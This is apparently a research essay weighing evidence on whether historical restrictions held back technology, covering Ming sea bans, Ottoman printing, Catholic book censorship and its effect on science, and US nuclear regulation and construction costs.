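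This is strong evidence that the crackdown increased piracy, although it was probably not the only cause. *The rise and fall of the Chinese pirates* (Murakami, 2017) names a shortage of money in circulation as another main factor. The decline in piracy after 1567 is harder to attribute to legal trade, because Ming commanders were defeating the pirates in the same years. The pirates concentrated on silk centres, so those victories would have reduced attacks there most even if the ban had remained. Kung and Ma control for the number of naval garrisons, but that number probably doesn't reflect the new troops and tactics that won the campaign.

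The study measures violence and has no data on how well the Chinese built ships, navigated or made guns, so evidence on those fields has to come from elsewhere.

### Shipbuilding

The clearest loss was in very large ships. Education About Asia describes Zheng He's "treasure ships" as over 400 feet long, although some naval historians doubt that a wooden hull of that length could survive at sea. The Ming never sent out such a fleet again, and the specialised skills used to build it were probably lost when its shipwrights died. This loss followed from the end of state funding, not from the ban on private trade, which had already been in force for decades when the fleet first sailed.

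Builders of ordinary ocean-going ships fared better, partly because the tribute system gave them legal work. From 1385 to 1435 the court supplied the Ryukyu kingdom with ships and trained sailors. Afterwards it let the Ryukyuans build ships in Fujian at their own expense. Around 1500, after more than a century of the ban, Japanese shipbuilders were adopting Chinese designs to make their vessels faster and more seaworthy. The navy also continued to order ships. In the mid-sixteenth century Li Zhaoxiang, who ran the imperial shipyards at Nanjing, compiled a book that described the vessels built there and gave their dimensions.

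The speed of the recovery after 1567 also suggests that shipbuilding skills had survived the bans, much as Japanese smiths could still make muskets in the 1850s. The government issued 16 permits a year for voyages to Luzon, in the Philippines, but Spanish records show that many more Chinese ships reached Manila.

Chinese seafaring survived the ban, but ships might have improved faster without it. Blussé (2017) cites the nautical inventions that the historian Joseph Needham credited to China, including the sternpost rudder, battened sails and watertight compartments. All of these are older than the Ming. Invention may have slowed under the ban, but a list of famous inventions is poor evidence for this because it omits gradual improvements to hulls and rigging.

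### Navigation and charts

Sailing directions continued to circulate. The Laud rutter, a navigator's guide now in Oxford's Bodleian Library, gives compass bearings for routes from China to Japan, the Philippines and Southeast Asia, and across the Indian Ocean to the mouth of the Persian Gulf. It probably derives from a guide printed in 1537, when private voyages were still illegal. The historian Timothy Brook takes it as evidence that knowledge of distant seas survived after Zheng He's expeditions ended. The Selden map, drawn for a Chinese merchant in Java in about 1607, shows a network of routes between Fujian and ports around the South China Sea.

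The court lost more knowledge than the merchants did, because its officials had destroyed the records of the voyages. Ending the state voyages probably also reduced first-hand experience of the Indian Ocean. The private networks that historians have traced in the fifteenth century ran mainly to the Malay peninsula, Java, the Philippines and Borneo, so fewer Chinese pilots would have sailed further west, even if books still recorded the bearings.

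The sea ban moved navigators and traders abroad. The historian Wang Gungwu argues that Chinese merchants in foreign ports had to stay indefinitely, and so formed permanent communities from which they went on trading. This movement makes the damage to navigation hard to measure, because a count of skilled pilots living in China would show a loss even if the same people were working from Malacca.

### Gunnery

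Gunnery advanced while the ban was in force. In the 1520s the Chinese began adopting a Portuguese-style cannon, which they called the *folangji*, and mounted it on their ships. According to the historian Kenneth Swope, a typical warship from Fujian in the late sixteenth century carried a heavy cannon, a mortar, six long-range guns called culverins, three lighter cannon and sixty fire lances. The government also encouraged imports of foreign muskets.

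The ban applied to private subjects, so the state could still acquire foreign weapons. The piracy that the crackdown provoked gave it a pressing reason to do so. Qi Jiguang, the best-known commander of the anti-pirate campaign, recruited local men, put cannon on almost all his ships and wrote training manuals. Korean forces later used the manuals against the Japanese invasion of 1592–98.

The contrast with peacetime Tokugawa Japan supports the view that demand mattered more to weapon-makers than restrictions on private people did. So the sea ban probably helped gunnery, but the coast suffered heavily for it. Kung and Ma cite local histories recording that 77 counties in Jiangsu and Zhejiang built walls against the pirates.

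### Did the bans cause China's later lag?

Kung and Ma place their study alongside work by Mark Elvin, John Hall and David Landes, who see autarky, or economic self-sufficiency, as a reason China's growth diverged from the West's. The argument is plausible because a country that shuts out foreign trade loses both markets and contact with foreign ideas.

Estimates of income per head fit poorly with the idea that the Ming sea bans caused China to fall behind Europe. Stephen Broadberry, Hanhui Guan and David Daokui Li (2018) reconstructed Chinese incomes from 980 to 1850 and concluded that China had fallen behind Italy by 1300, about seventy years before the first ban. Under the Ming, incomes fluctuated at a fairly high level, with no clear rise in the decades after private trade became legal in 1567. The steep fall came in the eighteenth century, under the Qing dynasty, when overseas trade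 was largely lawful. The Qing had lifted their own sea ban in 1684, and trade with Western merchants continued at Guangzhou after they were confined there in 1757.

This timing makes it unlikely that the Ming ban was the main cause of the gap, which widened over several centuries. Officials enforced the ban harshly for less than twenty years of the sixteenth century and often ignored it before that. The ban could still have contributed, because incomes that held steady under it might have grown without it. The estimates also rest on thin records of population, farming and prices.

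Historians offer several rival explanations. Kenneth Pomeranz, in *The Great Divergence* (2000), stresses Britain's conveniently placed coal and the land Europe gained in the Americas. Others point to competition among European states, which rewarded rulers who adopted new weapons and methods. Blussé mentions a suggestion that the enormous cost of controlling floods on the Yangzi and Yellow rivers played a part.

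Another explanation, argued by the historian Tonio Andrade, is that the Ming state tolerated overseas trade after 1567 but did not foster it. The Dutch government, by contrast, gave its East India Company the right to wage war and make treaties. When Spanish officials massacred some 20,000 Chinese residents of Manila in 1603, the Ming did not retaliate. This neglect outlasted the ban, so ending the ban earlier might have changed little unless the court had also taxed and protected the trade.

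Keeping out foreign learning may have done more harm than keeping out foreign goods. In *Diffusing Knowledge While Spreading God's Message*, Bai and Kung (2014) studied Protestant missions in 1,175 Chinese counties between 1840 and 1920. They estimate that one more Protestant communicant per 10,000 people raised the average county's urban share by 18.8 per cent, and attribute about 90 per cent of this effect to mission schools and hospitals. To test whether the missions caused the increase, they used the places to which missionaries probably fled from the Boxer Uprising of 1900. If they are right, China had been missing useful knowledge. However, much of that knowledge was newer than the Ming, and a Qing ban on Christianity, which followed a quarrel with the Pope over Chinese rites, had kept missionaries out since 1721.

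### Did stopping the fleets delay colonialism?

AI Impacts claims that the decision to stop Zheng He's fleets delayed colonialism worldwide by about 50 years, but gives no source. The figure may come from the gap between his last voyage, which ended in 1433, and the European voyages of the 1490s. That gap would be a delay only if the Chinese had been about to found colonies.

There is little sign that Zheng He's voyages were meant to build an overseas empire. He mainly sought tribute, bringing rulers lavish gifts and inviting them to send envoys to China. Macmillan notes that he also used force, fighting pirates near the Straits of Malacca and deposing rulers in Java, Sumatra and Sri Lanka. These victories could have led to an empire, but the Ming did not then settle colonists or take over the government of distant ports.

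The Ming decisions of the 1430s also did not delay European colonialism, which had already begun. Portugal captured Ceuta in North Africa in 1415 and began to settle Madeira in the 1420s, while Zheng He was still sailing. If the Chinese fleets had kept patrolling the Indian Ocean, they might have made it harder for the Portuguese to seize ports there after 1498. If so, stopping the fleets hastened European colonialism in Asia, which is the opposite of what AI Impacts claims.

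## Did restrictions on printing hold back science?

A restriction on printing could hurt science more directly than limits on guns or ships, because scholars build on what they read. The two cases people usually cite are the Ottoman Empire, which had no Muslim printing press until the 1720s, and the Catholic Church, which kept a list of forbidden books for four centuries. Historians know in detail what the Church forbade, but they are much less sure that the Ottoman sultans ever banned printing.

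### The reported Ottoman ban

In the usual account, Sultan Bayezid II outlawed printing in Arabic script in 1485 and his son Selim I renewed the order in 1515. Writers often tell the story as a warning against resisting technology, as the computer scientist Yann LeCun has done in debates about AI.

*Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (Schwartz, 2017) traces the claim of a ban to 1584, when André Thevet, a French Franciscan priest and geographer, became the first person known to have published it. He was writing a century after the first of the two supposed edicts, neither of which survives. Ottoman authors adopted the claim in the nineteenth century, and twentieth-century historians came to treat it as a standard fact. In the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Did Ottoman Sultans ban print?*, Schwartz argues that early modern European scholars wanted to explain why the Ottomans did not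 print, and that a ban fitted their low opinion of the empire. She also objects to asking what took the Ottomans so long, because the question assumes that printing would have changed their society as it changed Europe.

The missing edicts do not settle the matter. In *Printing banned by Islam?*, a blog post later updated with a summary of Schwartz's article, Pearse (2009) asks whether many edicts of any kind survive from those reigns. If few do, the loss of these two would not be surprising.

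Other evidence counts against a general ban on print. Bayezid himself received a printed Italian geography with maps in the 1480s. Jewish refugees from Spain opened a press in Istanbul in 1493, and Armenian and Greek printers followed in 1567 and 1627. İstanbul Tarihi's *The Printing Presses of Istanbul (1453-1839)* calls reports of the bans unfounded and notes that traders sold European books printed in Arabic type in the empire from early on. One was an Arabic version of Euclid's geometry, printed in Rome in 1594, which Sultan Murad III permitted by edict. A narrower rule could still have stopped Muslims from printing in Arabic script inside the empire.

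The first Muslim press opened with the Ottoman sultan's support. Ibrahim Müteferrika, a Hungarian-born convert to Islam who served at court, obtained a permit in 1727 that excluded religious works, and he published his first book, a dictionary, in 1729. Ayalon writes in *The Arabic Print Revolution* that the sultan listed as many as ten benefits of printing in his edict and predicted that books would become numerous. But Müteferrika printed only about 17 titles, and Ayalon dates the real beginning of Turkish and Arabic printing in the empire to the nineteenth century.

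This slow start suggests that a ban had not been the main obstacle. When the Ming licensed private sea trade in 1567, more ships sailed than the licences allowed, because merchants had long wanted to trade. No similar rush of printers followed the 1727 permit. The comparison is imperfect, since the permit went to a single workshop and excluded the religious books that many readers wanted most.

### Why a ruler might accept guns and resist printing

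The Ottomans were not hostile to new technology in general. They first encountered firearms in the 1380s, and within a few decades the janissaries, the sultan's standing infantry, were using them. By the mid-sixteenth century most janissaries carried guns. *The Political Economy of Mass Printing* (Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin, 2010) models why a ruler might welcome guns but restrict the press.

In the model, a ruler wants as much tax revenue as possible. He claims a share of the surplus his subjects produce, but evasion and corruption reduce what he collects. People who accept his rule as legitimate pay more willingly, so legitimacy raises his effective tax rate. Soldiers can supply legitimacy through force, and religious authorities can supply it through loyalty.

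A new technology changes his revenue in two ways. It makes the surplus larger, and it also strengthens or weakens the people who make his subjects willing to pay. Let θ stand for how productively the ruler allows people to use the technology, where 1 means they do not use it at all and θ* is its most productive use. The surplus grows in proportion to θ, while the effective tax rate is proportional to e^(γθ). The number γ is positive if the technology adds to the ruler's legitimacy and negative if it undermines it. Revenue is the product of the two:

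revenue = β₀ × S₀ × θ × e^(γθ)

Here S₀ is the surplus without the technology, and β₀ sets the level of the tax rate. Revenue rises with θ as long as 1 + γθ is positive. If γ is above −1/θ*, the ruler gains from every use of the technology and does not restrict it. If γ lies between −1 and −1/θ*, he allows uses only up to θ = −1/γ. If γ is below −1, even the first use lowers his revenue, so he bans the technology.

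The table applies the formula to a hypothetical technology that could triple the surplus (θ* = 3). The ruler's revenue without the technology is set at 100.

| Effect on the ruler's legitimacy | γ | Revenue with limited use (θ = 2) | Revenue with full use (θ = 3) | His best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthens it | +0.1 | 221 | 366 | Allow everything |
| Weakens it slightly | −0.2 | 164 | 201 | Allow everything |
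| Weakens it considerably | −0.5 | 121 | 110 | Allow some uses |
| Weakens it severely | −1.2 | 60 | 27 | Ban it |

In the third row society would produce more with full use, but the ruler would collect less.

Ottoman sultans had good reason to adopt guns. Their soldiers collected taxes, so better weapons made collection cheaper, and a sultan without guns would have lost territory to rivals who had them. Coşgel and colleagues contrast this with printing, which threatened the religious authorities on whom the sultan relied for loyalty. European kings had less to fear from the press, since the Church had lost much of its power to legitimise them more than a century before it appeared. In the eighteenth century the sultans found other sources of legitimacy and could then permit printing.

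*Guns and Books* (Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin, 2009) sets out an earlier version of the model, which also includes the danger of revolt. The ruler has to pay powerful groups enough to keep them loyal, and has to pay them more if a technology makes rebellion more likely to succeed. This applied to guns as well as to printing. The Ottomans tried to keep firearms from the general public, but discharged soldiers used theirs in banditry and uprisings in the countryside. Coşgel and colleagues judge that this danger was small compared with what the sultans gained from a better-armed military.

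The model fits some details well. A ruler protecting Muslim clerics would have little reason to stop Jews from printing in Hebrew, and he might well exclude religious books from the first Muslim permit. But nobody has measured γ. The model implies that γ was strongly negative if a ruler banned a technology and higher if he permitted it, so a single case can hardly prove the model wrong. The model also assumes that the sultans restricted printing. Coşgel and colleagues wrote in 2009 that the Ottomans "banned" the press in the fifteenth century. In the 2012 revision of their later paper, they wrote that the Ottomans "regulated" it heavily. If Schwartz is right about the sources, even the milder claim needs better evidence.

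### Scribes, type and readers

Titleman's *Mobility, Change, and A Shared History* lists the other common explanations for the late start: opposition from scribes, the difficulty of printing Arabic, and the lack of a market for printed books.

Scribes earned their living by copying, so they had reason to oppose the press. But Coşgel and colleagues note that the scribes' guild of Paris delayed printing by only 20 years. Istanbul's copyists could hardly have held it off for more than two centuries unless the sultan backed them or their customers preferred handwritten books.

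Arabic script is harder to print because its letters join and change shape depending on their position in a word, so a printer needs many more pieces of type. This made a press expensive to start but not impossible, since printers in Italy were producing Arabic books in the sixteenth century.

Weak demand is the best explanation for why so few people copied Müteferrika's press after 1727. Ayalon describes the press as an accident in an environment that was not ready for it. Non-Muslims also ran small presses. İstanbul Tarihi counts only 21 works printed between 1731 and 1769 at Moscopole, a town in what is now Albania. Demand is a less certain explanation for the centuries before 1727. Few people may have wanted printed books because they had never had cheap ones, so an early restriction could have kept demand low long after officials stopped enforcing it.

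### Did late printing slow Ottoman science?

Handwritten books were expensive, and copyists introduced errors into tables and diagrams, so the lack of a press could have slowed astronomy, medicine and geography. The size of any such effect is unknown. Coşgel and colleagues explain why printing came late but do not estimate how much harm the delay did.

Manuscripts carried new science into the Ottoman Empire. In the early 1660s an Ottoman scholar translated a French work on astronomy that described the Copernican system, in which the Earth moves around the Sun. The system first appeared in print in Turkish in 1732, when Müteferrika discussed it in his edition of a world geography. In this instance, the lack of a press delayed the wide circulation of an idea that had already arrived in manuscript.

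A comparison between Ottoman and European science also cannot isolate the effect of printing, because the two differed in too many other ways. In 1580, for example, Murad III, who later allowed the printed Euclid into the empire, ordered the demolition of Istanbul's observatory only a few years after it was built. The demolition was a serious loss to astronomy and was unrelated to printing.

A comparison within the empire would be more informative. Jewish physicians had access to a local press from 1493 and Muslim physicians did not, so a historian could compare how much medical writing each group produced before and after that date. This test would still be seriously flawed, because many Jewish physicians had just arrived from Spain and their output would probably have risen even without a press.

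### What the Index prohibited

The Catholic Church left the printing press legal but restricted what people could print and read. Earlier prohibitions had been local and limited. In 1559, as Protestantism spread, Pope Paul IV issued the first long Roman list of prohibited books. The Council of Trent, a meeting of bishops to reform the Church, revised it in 1564 as the *Index Librorum Prohibitorum*, or Index of Forbidden Books. The first part named heretics and banned everything they had written or would write. The second listed particular works by authors who remained in the Church, and the third covered anonymous books.

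The Inquisition, the Church's courts for prosecuting heresy, enforced the Index of forbidden books. Readers of those books risked excommunication and loss of property. The consequences for authors varied widely. The Church burned the philosopher Giordano Bruno in 1600, but the poet John Barclay moved to Rome at the Pope's invitation eight years after his name went on the Index, and lived there until he died.

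The Church was mostly concerned with theology, but some of the ideas it banned were scientific. Pope Clement VII liked what he heard of Copernicus's theory in 1533, but in 1616 the Church condemned it as absurd and heretical and put Copernicus's book on the Index. The Church also censored supporters of atomism, the view that matter consists of indivisible particles. These bans make spillover harder to measure, because astronomy was the target when censors banned a book about the Earth's motion. Harm counts as spillover only if it reached work the Church had not meant to suppress.

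### An estimate for Italy

Blasutto and de la Croix (2023), in *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy*, tried to measure the damage done by censorship. They compiled data on nearly 3,000 published members of Italian universities and academies between 1400 and 1750, and checked which had works on the Index. They measured each scholar's output by counting their publications in today's library catalogues, including later editions.

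| Period | Median publications per scholar, Italy | Median, Britain and Ireland | Median, all Europe | Italian scholars with a censored work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1400–1469 | 72 | 15 | 27 | 7% |
| 1470–1539 | 93 | 77 | 53 | 11% |
| 1540–1609 | 73 | 146 | 61 | 8% |
| 1610–1679 | 40 | 210 | 59 | 7% |
| 1680–1749 | 27 | 137 | 51 | 5% |

The last column begins before 1559 because the Church also censored authors who were already dead. The early British figures are unreliable, since they come from only 15 scholars in the first period and 57 in the second.

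At first the censors mostly targeted prominent authors. Among scholars of 1470–1539, the median censored author had nearly 13 times as many publications as the median for all scholars. By 1680–1749 the ratio had fallen to about six. One explanation is that talented people had turned to safer subjects. Michelangelo Ricci, a capable Roman mathematician born in 1619, gave up mathematics for Church law and became an authority on it.

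Blasutto and de la Croix built a model to estimate what would have happened without censorship. It divides knowledge into two kinds, compliant and revolutionary, and treats each 70-year period as a generation. It works in four steps:

1. Members of each generation read a number of books of both kinds and remember the best of each.
2. They combine what they have read with a new idea, and each author prepares two projects, one compliant and one revolutionary.
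3. Printers choose between the projects according to quality and price.
4. The Church removes a fraction β of the revolutionary books before the next generation can read them.

If m is the share of revolutionary work in one generation, its share in the next is:

(1 − β)m² / [(1 − β)m² + (1 − m)²]

The share of revolutionary work is squared because, when such work is more common, readers find more of it and what they find is better. This creates a tipping point, which is 50 per cent without censorship. Revolutionary work takes over in the long run if its share starts above that point and dies out if it starts below. Censorship raises the tipping point to 1/(2 − β). Blasutto and de la Croix estimate β at 18 per cent, which puts the tipping point at about 55 per cent.

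The estimated revolutionary share in 1470–1539 is 52 per cent, between the two thresholds. It therefore falls to 29 per cent by 1680–1749 in the simulation with censorship, but rises to 62 per cent in the simulation without it. Fairly light censorship could thus reverse the direction of Italian scholarship.

The main result is that the "average log publication per scholar" would have been 43 per cent higher in the final period without censorship. Stockholm School of Economics' *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy*, a notice announcing the article, reports this as a 43 per cent decrease in scholarly publication. That greatly understates the estimated loss, because the percentage applies to the logarithm of publications, on a scale where adding 1 multiplies the number itself by about 2.7. The simulated average is 4.2 with censorship and 6.0 without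 it, so a typical scholar would have had about six times as many publications without censorship. Applying the 43 per cent to the average in the real data, which was 3.4, gives an increase of more than fourfold.

Blasutto and de la Croix also divide the loss between its two causes. The decline in quality within each kind of work would have produced 68 per cent of the loss if the mix of subjects had stayed the same, and the shift towards compliant work would have produced 83 per cent if quality had stayed the same. These figures add up to more than 100 per cent because the effects overlap. Once censorship has weakened revolutionary work, abandoning it does less damage. When the overlap is shared out in proportion, the decline in quality from missing books accounts for about 45 per cent of the loss and the move to safe subjects for about 55 per cent.

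Italy's economic troubles explain less. Income per head fell by about 20 per cent after 1470, so people in the model bought fewer books. If income had held steady, the average log would have been 12 per cent higher. Plague and shorter lives had smaller effects.

### How reliable is the Italian estimate?

The pattern in the data is solid, but the size of the estimated loss depends heavily on the model. Blasutto and de la Croix inferred that 52 per cent of Italian work was revolutionary from the share of censored authors and the output of scholars as a whole. That figure is very close to the tipping point. In their model, a starting share of 48 per cent would have fallen to about 35 per cent even without censorship, while a starting share of 60 per cent would have risen to 86 per cent despite it.

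They tested other assumptions, including imperfect enforcement, self-censorship and different samples of scholars, and the estimate ranged from 27 to 59 per cent. They also ran the model for Britain with censorship set to zero and a lower starting level of knowledge. Its predictions matched the rise in British output fairly closely, although they had not used the British figures to estimate it. This is encouraging, but one country is a weak test, and zero is not quite right for Britain because the government licensed printing for most of the period until 1695.

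The decline also appeared in every field Blasutto and de la Croix could identify. They take this as evidence that a change in the mix of fields did not cause it. But fields with little to fear from the censors also offer a useful comparison. If they declined as much as astronomy did, either the harm spread well beyond the banned ideas or something other than censorship was hurting Italian scholarship. The model cannot distinguish between these explanations, and it predicts that compliant work improved under censorship as talent moved into it.

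Finally, a count of library holdings partly reflects what later generations chose to reprint and keep. It also covers poets and theologians, so it measures scholarship in general rather than science alone.

### Comparing Catholic and Protestant cities

Cabello (2024), in *The Counter-Reformation, Science, and Long-Term Growth*, relied less on a theoretical model. The Counter-Reformation, the Catholic response to Protestantism, included book bans, limits on foreign study and the persecution of heretics. Cabello counted notable scientists in 649 European cities, using biographies from Wikidata, an online database linked to Wikipedia. He then compared the growth in scientists per head from the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries to the seventeenth.

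The number of scientists per head grew by 59 log points less in Catholic cities than in Protestant ones, leaving Catholic cities with about 45 per cent fewer than if they had kept pace. Among cities within 100 kilometres of each other on opposite sides of a religious border, the shortfall was about 52 per cent. Catholic and Protestant cities had followed similar trends beforehand, as a difference-in-differences comparison requires.

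The timing also fits. Catholic cities in Germany fell behind after 1521, when the emperor banned Luther's works. Spain began to decline after 1558, when the discovery of secret Protestant groups led the crown to make owning forbidden books punishable by death and to restrict study abroad. France, which tolerated Protestants from 1598 to 1685, did much better than Spain in those years.

The Low Countries come closest to a natural experiment. The revolt against Spain began in the south in 1566 and spread north. Spain reconquered only the south, largely because its troops arrived overland from Italy and rivers and other natural defences protected the north. Antwerp was the region's leading birthplace of scientists in the sixteenth century but a minor one in the seventeenth, while cities in the independent north moved ahead. Military geography did much to fix the border, so differences in local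 culture are a less likely explanation for this divergence.

Antwerp also suffered siege, emigration and the loss of trade. Cabello finds that war, plague and economic decline do not explain the general pattern, and that too few scientists moved across the religious border to account for it. These findings make censorship and persecution more plausible causes, but they cannot fully separate the effects of either from the other effects of Spanish rule in a single city like Antwerp.

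### Objections from historians

Many historians of science reject the idea that the Counter-Reformation crippled Catholic science and see it as a remnant of the "Black Legend", early modern propaganda against Spain and the Church. Steven Shapin argues that the view of the Church as simply "antiscientific" is no longer sustainable, and Henry Kamen maintains that the Inquisition was never able to dictate Spain's culture. The Jesuits, a leading Catholic order, taught science in their schools and produced respected astronomers. Direct clashes like the trial of Galileo were rare.

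These points refute the caricature of a Church at war with science, but they do not rule out a decline. A government can support astronomy lectures while making foreign books harder to obtain. Cabello's data may also be biased, because propaganda may have influenced which scientists later encyclopedias included. He answers this by comparing Catholic cities with one another, since a bias against Catholics in general would not produce a gap between them. Cities that hosted an inquisitorial tribunal had about 30 per cent fewer scientists per head than expected from the growth of other Catholic cities.

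Cabello finds that science also grew more slowly in cities where Calvinists made up more than 80 per cent of the population, so the problem was not limited to Catholicism. He concludes that Protestant leaders also tried to impose their beliefs, but were too divided to enforce them as effectively as Catholic leaders did.

It is hard to tell which of the many Catholic measures damaged science. Persecution alone does not explain the pattern. Spain had its own Inquisition from 1478, and Kamen estimates that more than three-quarters of its executions took place before 1510, but Spanish science did not collapse until after 1558. The southern Low Countries suffered a similar decline without a Spanish-style Inquisition. Spain imposed book bans and restrictions on foreign study within about a year of each other, so their effects are difficult to separate.

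Cabello's evidence partly conflicts with the Italian model. If talent had moved out of science, Catholic universities should have appointed fewer scientists, but they kept appointing them at about the same rate as Protestant ones. Their scholars' fame and number of publications fell instead. The two findings are compatible if scientists kept their posts and chose safer problems. For example, a mathematician could stay with classical geometry and avoid the infinitely small quantities that the Jesuits opposed on philosophical grounds.

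Dewitte et al., in *Science under Inquisition*, estimate a smaller loss, with the Roman Inquisition reducing scientific scholarship in Italy by about 24 per cent.

| Study | Restriction | Measure | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blasutto and de la Croix | Censorship of books in Italy | Average log publications per scholar, 1680–1749 | 4.2, against 6.0 without censorship |
| Cabello | The whole Counter-Reformation | Notable scientists per head in Catholic cities | About 45% fewer |
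| Dewitte et al. | The Roman Inquisition in Italy | Scientific scholarship | About 24% lower |

The three figures measure different things, so averaging them would be meaningless, but they all point in the same direction. Dewitte et al. also find that the Inquisition harmed science in the rest of Europe, through migration and the loss of shared knowledge. If so, comparisons between Catholic and Protestant places understate the total damage, because science in the Protestant places suffered too.

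### Restricting a machine and restricting ideas

The Ottoman story would be the closer parallel to a technology ban, because printing was a general tool that scholars in many fields could have used. But it is also the weaker case, since the ban itself is doubtful, people could still circulate the same ideas by hand, and there is no estimate here of what science lost. The Catholic restrictions are well documented, and the evidence that they harmed science is fairly strong, but the censors were targeting ideas, so some of the loss was intended.

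The clearest sign of a spillover comes from Spain, where scientific works fell from nearly 2 per cent of printing when the first comprehensive Spanish index appeared in 1559 to 0.2 per cent in the decade after the index of 1630. Cabello also examined a sample of books that the Inquisition had confiscated. Science made up a much larger share of these books than of the titles on the index, and most of the scientific books were not on the index in force at the time. Booksellers could therefore lose scientific books that were legal, which gave them a good reason not to stock more. Japan's 1630 ban on Chinese books with Jesuit connections similarly affected mathematics and astronomy, but the works affected there were on the list of banned books.

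## Did regulation stop nuclear power in the United States?

The United States never banned nuclear power nationally, though some states restrict new plants. Utilities stopped ordering reactors in the 1970s, and the cost of finishing those already under construction rose steeply. *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), a presidential order published in the Federal Register, states that the government authorised 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that utilities later completed, and that only two of those authorised since then have entered commercial operation.

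In that order, President Trump blames the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors. If he is right, tightening regulation had much the same effect as a ban. But electricity demand was also growing more slowly, interest rates were high, and the industry had trouble managing construction.

### From boom to standstill

Costs fell in the 1960s as manufacturers moved from small demonstration reactors to larger plants. Part of the fall came from a sales tactic in which General Electric and Westinghouse sold several early plants at fixed prices and lost money on them. *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* (Pielke, 2026) reports that plants completed in that decade took 40 to 60 months to build and cost roughly $1,000 per kilowatt of capacity. By the late 1970s the same types of reactor routinely took 150 to 200 months, and plants completed after 1979 cost as much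 as nearly $11,000 per kilowatt. These are "overnight" costs in 2010 dollars, which exclude interest during construction.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over in 1975 from the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated the industry. By then orders were already collapsing, from dozens of reactors in 1973 to only a handful a year after 1974. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and the NRC suspended licensing while it rewrote its rules. The accident came too late to have caused the initial fall in orders, but it may be why the remaining projects became so expensive.

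Utilities still finished many of the plants they had begun, and American nuclear output more than doubled between the accident and 1990. But no one started a new plant for decades. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) counts only two projects begun since the 1990s, each with two reactors. The owners of V.C. Summer in South Carolina abandoned the project in 2017 after spending $9 billion. The Vogtle reactors in Georgia entered service in 2023 and 2024 and cost about $35 billion, up from an initial estimate of $14 billion.

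### How the regulatory ratchet works

New safety rules cost the most when they apply to a half-built plant. If the regulator issues a rule on protecting cables from fire, engineers have to revise their drawings, crews have to tear out finished work, and inspectors have to check the replacement. Meanwhile, the owner keeps paying wages to idle workers and interest on everything it has already spent. The delay also leaves more time for the regulator to issue another rule before the plant opens.

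Pielke cites the energy analyst Charles Komanoff, who counted 21 official guides to acceptable design and construction in 1971 and 143 in 1978. Officials often applied the guides to plants already under construction.

The Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favours nuclear power, thinks "ratchet" is the wrong image because costs rose in two distinct steps. Its paper *It's the Regulation, Stupid* places the first step after a 1971 court ruling on the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, which made regulators apply a new environmental law to reactors much more thoroughly. Licensing stopped for about two years, and reactors completed under the resulting rules took over two years longer to build and cost about 25 per cent more. The second step followed the Three Mile Island accident. In a 2016 study by Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, reactors under construction at the time of the accident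 and finished later had a median cost 2.8 times that of earlier plants and took 2.2 times as long to build.

Two cost models from the 1980s indicate how much disruption could add to the cost of a nuclear plant. Both describe a 1,144-megawatt American plant entering service in 1987. Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns*, use one as an example of a well-run project, which takes 72 months and costs $1.456 billion before interest. The other represents the median American experience, taking 98 months and costing $2.529 billion.

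Adding interest shows how much of the damage comes from delay. If the builder spends money at an even pace, the average dollar earns interest for the lender over half the construction period. With C as the cost before interest, r as the yearly interest rate and T as the construction time in years, the final bill is roughly:

C × (1 + r)^(T/2)

For the well-run plant at 10 per cent interest, this gives 1.456 × 1.1³, or $1.94 billion. The third row of the table shows a different kind of delay. The builder finishes in 72 months, but the plant then stands idle for 26 months before it is allowed to operate, and interest accumulates on the whole bill during that wait.

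| Project | Cost before interest | Total at 4% interest | Total at 10% interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-run plant, 72 months | $1.46bn | $1.64bn | $1.94bn |
| Same work spread over 98 months | $1.46bn | $1.71bn | $2.15bn |
| Same work in 72 months, then 26 months idle | $1.46bn | $1.78bn | $2.38bn |
| Median plant, 98 months with extra work | $2.53bn | $2.97bn | $3.73bn |

At 10 per cent interest, the idle plant costs 23 per cent more than the well-run one, with no extra work done. Spreading the same work over 98 months adds only 11 per cent, because the builder borrows much of the money later. The median plant is far more expensive than either, mainly because it used more labour and materials. Interest accounts for about 40 per cent of the gap between the median plant and the well-run one at the higher rate, and about 19 per cent at the lower rate. Forsyth and colleagues use 4 per cent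 in their own model and note that this is very low for the 1980s. High interest rates therefore made every delay more expensive, whether or not the regulator had caused it.

### What the cost studies attribute to regulation

Forsyth and colleagues also estimated who was responsible for the difference between the two plants. In their model, the regulator caused 22 per cent of the extra cost and 13 per cent of the extra time. The design and management team caused 41 per cent of the extra cost and 28 per cent of the extra time, while equipment suppliers caused 40 per cent of the extra time by delivering late. These shares depend on assumptions as well as records. For example, the model attributes all the rework that results from starting construction with an unfinished design to the regulator, and its figure for poor productivity comes from recent experience at Vogtle.

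Using historical cost accounts, Eash-Gates and colleagues found that 72 per cent of the rise in costs between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect expenses such as engineering, supervision, temporary buildings and payroll insurance. Pielke cites this figure in his case against mid-construction rule changes. It is not an estimate of regulation's share, because indirect expenses included both compliance with new safety rules and the ordinary running costs of construction projects that were taking too long.

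Eash-Gates and colleagues' closest estimate of the effect of regulation covers only the containment building, the airtight steel and concrete shell around the reactor. Its cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attribute about 30 per cent of the increase to safety staff and inspectors interrupting work on site, another 30 per cent to research and design changes, and most of the rest to a decline in workers' performance that safety rules did not directly cause.

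The 30 per cent figure could understate the full effect of regulation, because safety goals influenced the design changes and the constant revisions hurt morale. It is also a poor guide to the slowdown of the 1970s and 1980s. The direct cost of containment was 3 to 4 per cent of a plant's total, and 80 per cent of the increase in that cost came after 1987, when Westinghouse adopted a new design with a much thicker steel shell.

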